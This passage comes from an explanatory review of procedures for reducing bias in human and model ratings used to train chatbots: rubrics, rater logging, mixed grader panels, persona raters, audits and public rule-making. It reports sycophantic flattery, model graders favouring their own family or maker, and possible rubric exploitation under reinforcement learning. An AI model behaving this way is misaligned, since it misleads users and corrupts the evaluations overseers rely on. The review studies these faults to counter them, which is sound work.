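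These are good results, and unlike most in this section, they come from trained chatbots. But no human rater in the experiments had a personal stake. The sycophantic leaning came from a model, and the gender bias was artificial.

The rubric's test for sycophancy improves on the fixed penalty for agreement that Shapira and colleagues derived. The grader compares the model's answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, so a model that would have agreed with a true belief anyway isn't penalized. Users with real expertise are a harder case, because a model that rightly changes its answer after hearing an expert's opinion would look as though it were flattering her.

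The method needs many more judgments than a simple preference does, and errors in scoring can still let sycophantic answers through. It gives no direct control over faults missing from the list, and a company might not think to list favouritism toward itself. Gaebler and colleagues chose the best answers from a fixed set, so they don't know whether reinforcement learning, which optimizes more strongly, would produce answers that exploit the rubric.

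### Recording who rated what

Some biases go undetected because developers don't keep the records that would reveal them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions may change what raters reward. Preference datasets usually contain prompts, replies and choices, and often the times. They less reliably identify raters and usually leave out workload, breaks and what a rater had read earlier.

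Suppose raters choose the more comforting reply 50% of the time in their first hour and 60% in their fourth. If half the data comes from each hour, comforting replies win 55% of comparisons, and collecting more data in the same way won't change that. If the developer recorded the hour of each rating, they could see the shift and decide which choices to trust. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no data yet.

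Records similar to those for strain would also help with personal stakes. If a developer recorded who wrote each prompt, it could compare a rater's choices on her own prompts with her choices on other people's. Her general taste would affect both and largely cancel out, much as general strictness did in the study by Sachdeva and colleagues. Recording raters' employers would allow a similar check on answers about those companies.

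Logging doesn't reduce bias by itself. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues) notes that cognitive biases go unnoticed unless someone specifically checks for them, so a developer would have to analyse the records as well as keep them. The main drawback is the risk to privacy. A file that links people's religion, employer and working hours to their opinions is sensitive, and raters who know about it may choose more cautiously.

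### Graders from other model families

If a model grader favours models from its own family, the developer can use a grader from another company or a panel of graders from different companies. In the comparison by Awuni and colleagues, graders gave their own families a bonus of 3.4 to 8.4 points. When all four graders' scores count equally, each family's bonus shrinks to a quarter of its size, or 0.9 to 2.1 points. Because every family still gets some bonus, the largest advantage that favouritism gives one family over another is about 1.3 points.

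When one grader on a panel came from the same model family as one of the candidates, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel. A panel of only Gemma graders differed on 58.3%, but most of that difference was probably not favouritism. Gemma chose a different winner in 78.8% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, and seems mostly to have picked whichever came first. Awuni and colleagues therefore recommend judging every pair in both orders and reporting how the results change with the panel.

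Pombal and colleagues combined graders from five families by majority vote on criteria that a program could check. The panel was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, though some remained. Including good graders mattered more than including different families. *CoEval* (2026) found that a panel's composition mattered more than its size, and that a single grader's scores could even be negatively correlated with the correct answers. Adding more graders of the same kind, or a weak grader for variety, is therefore unlikely to help much.

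Mixed panels can't remove a bias that all the graders share. In the audits of company bias, for instance, Gemini and an agent built on Qwen also leaned toward Anthropic. To detect a shared bias, researchers need a standard from outside the panel. *Play Favorites* (2025) used the average scores of three specially trained human raters, which brings back the expense that model graders were supposed to avoid. Even without human raters, four graders judging each pair in both orders make eight judgments instead of one. These studies tested the grades but did not train chatbots on them.

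### Language models as stand-ins for group members

A model given a persona could also stand in for raters who are hard to recruit. Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, used 1,200 machine-written statements that crowdworkers had already labelled, covering six groups. They told Gemini 2.0 Flash that it belonged either to the group a statement described or to a contrasting one, such as men for statements about women.

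With these simple personas, the in-group version matched the crowdworkers' labels better than the contrasting version for all six groups, but Gemini matched them best with no persona. For statements about women, its F1 score was 0.68 as a woman, 0.62 as a man and 0.76 without a persona. With either persona, it missed more of the hateful statements than it did without one.

The researchers also had the model write detailed personas based on Wikipedia searches. With these, the in-group versions beat the model without a persona for four of the six groups, but for statements about Black people and Mexicans, Gemini did better with a white persona than with an in-group one. The personas could also be stereotypes, such as a devout Catholic in a small rural town who worries about moral decline and wants stricter border controls.

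The comparison with crowdworkers doesn't show whether a Muslim persona judges as Muslims do, because the labels didn't come specifically from Muslims. Giorgi and colleagues compared personas with real group members and found little agreement. Personas are very cheap, but so far there is little reason to treat them as substitutes for the people they imitate.

### Outside evaluation and public input

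The procedures above still leave the developer in charge of the rules. Outside researchers can test a finished model for favouritism toward its maker, as the audits did, but they can't make the company change anything. The GPT-4o update showed that a warning may not be enough unless it can delay a release.

A company can instead involve the public earlier, when it writes the rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. They then trained a model on the resulting rules. This model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own rules and performed about as well on language and mathematics.

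This is evidence that a company can train a usable model on public rules. It doesn't show that such rules reduce bias toward the company, because the comparison covered stereotypes and ability rather than answers about Anthropic. The organisers also had to combine and reword the public's proposals, which gave them some influence over the rules. Members of the public also have stakes of their own. A vote among 1,000 people will include few members of any small group, so the rules could overlook the same people that majority labels do.

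### The procedures compared

| Procedure | Stake it addresses | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating prompt authors from raters | Prompt author's | Proposed only | Loses what the author knows |
| Splitting the task | Prompt author's or target group's | Proposed only | Two sets of raters, less privacy |
| Jury learning | Target group's and majority's | Trained classifiers: 14% of verdicts changed | Raters' personal details, power for whoever assigns seats |
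| Predicting others' judgments | Prompt author's or target group's | Survey questions with known answers, no chatbot replies | An extra question, and interest can survive |
| Hiding names | Employer's or model grader's | Ratings: ended the coding agents' label bias | Very low, but no help with answers about the company |
| Rewriting answers in one style | Model grader's | Ratings: less self-preference | Extra model calls, some loss of real differences |
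| Detailed guidelines | Raters' own interests and beliefs | Ratings: much higher agreement | More influence for the rule writers |
| Training raters or changing the question | Raters' own preferences | Ratings and game-playing programs: mixed results | Time and fatigue |
| Rubrics with restricted weights | Any interest that rewards a listed fault | Trained chatbots: less sycophancy, no raters with a stake | Many more judgments, little control over unlisted faults |
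| Logging raters and sessions | Can reveal most kinds | Proposed only | Privacy |
| Graders from several families | Model grader's | Ratings: less self-preference, but not none | Several times as many judgments |
| Persona raters | Meant to replace target group members | Ratings: simple personas did worse than none | Very low, with a risk of stereotypes |
| Outside evaluation | Developer's | Audits of released models found own-company bias | The company can ignore the results |
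| Public input on rules | Developer's | One trained model: less social bias, own-company bias untested | Slow, and small groups have few votes |
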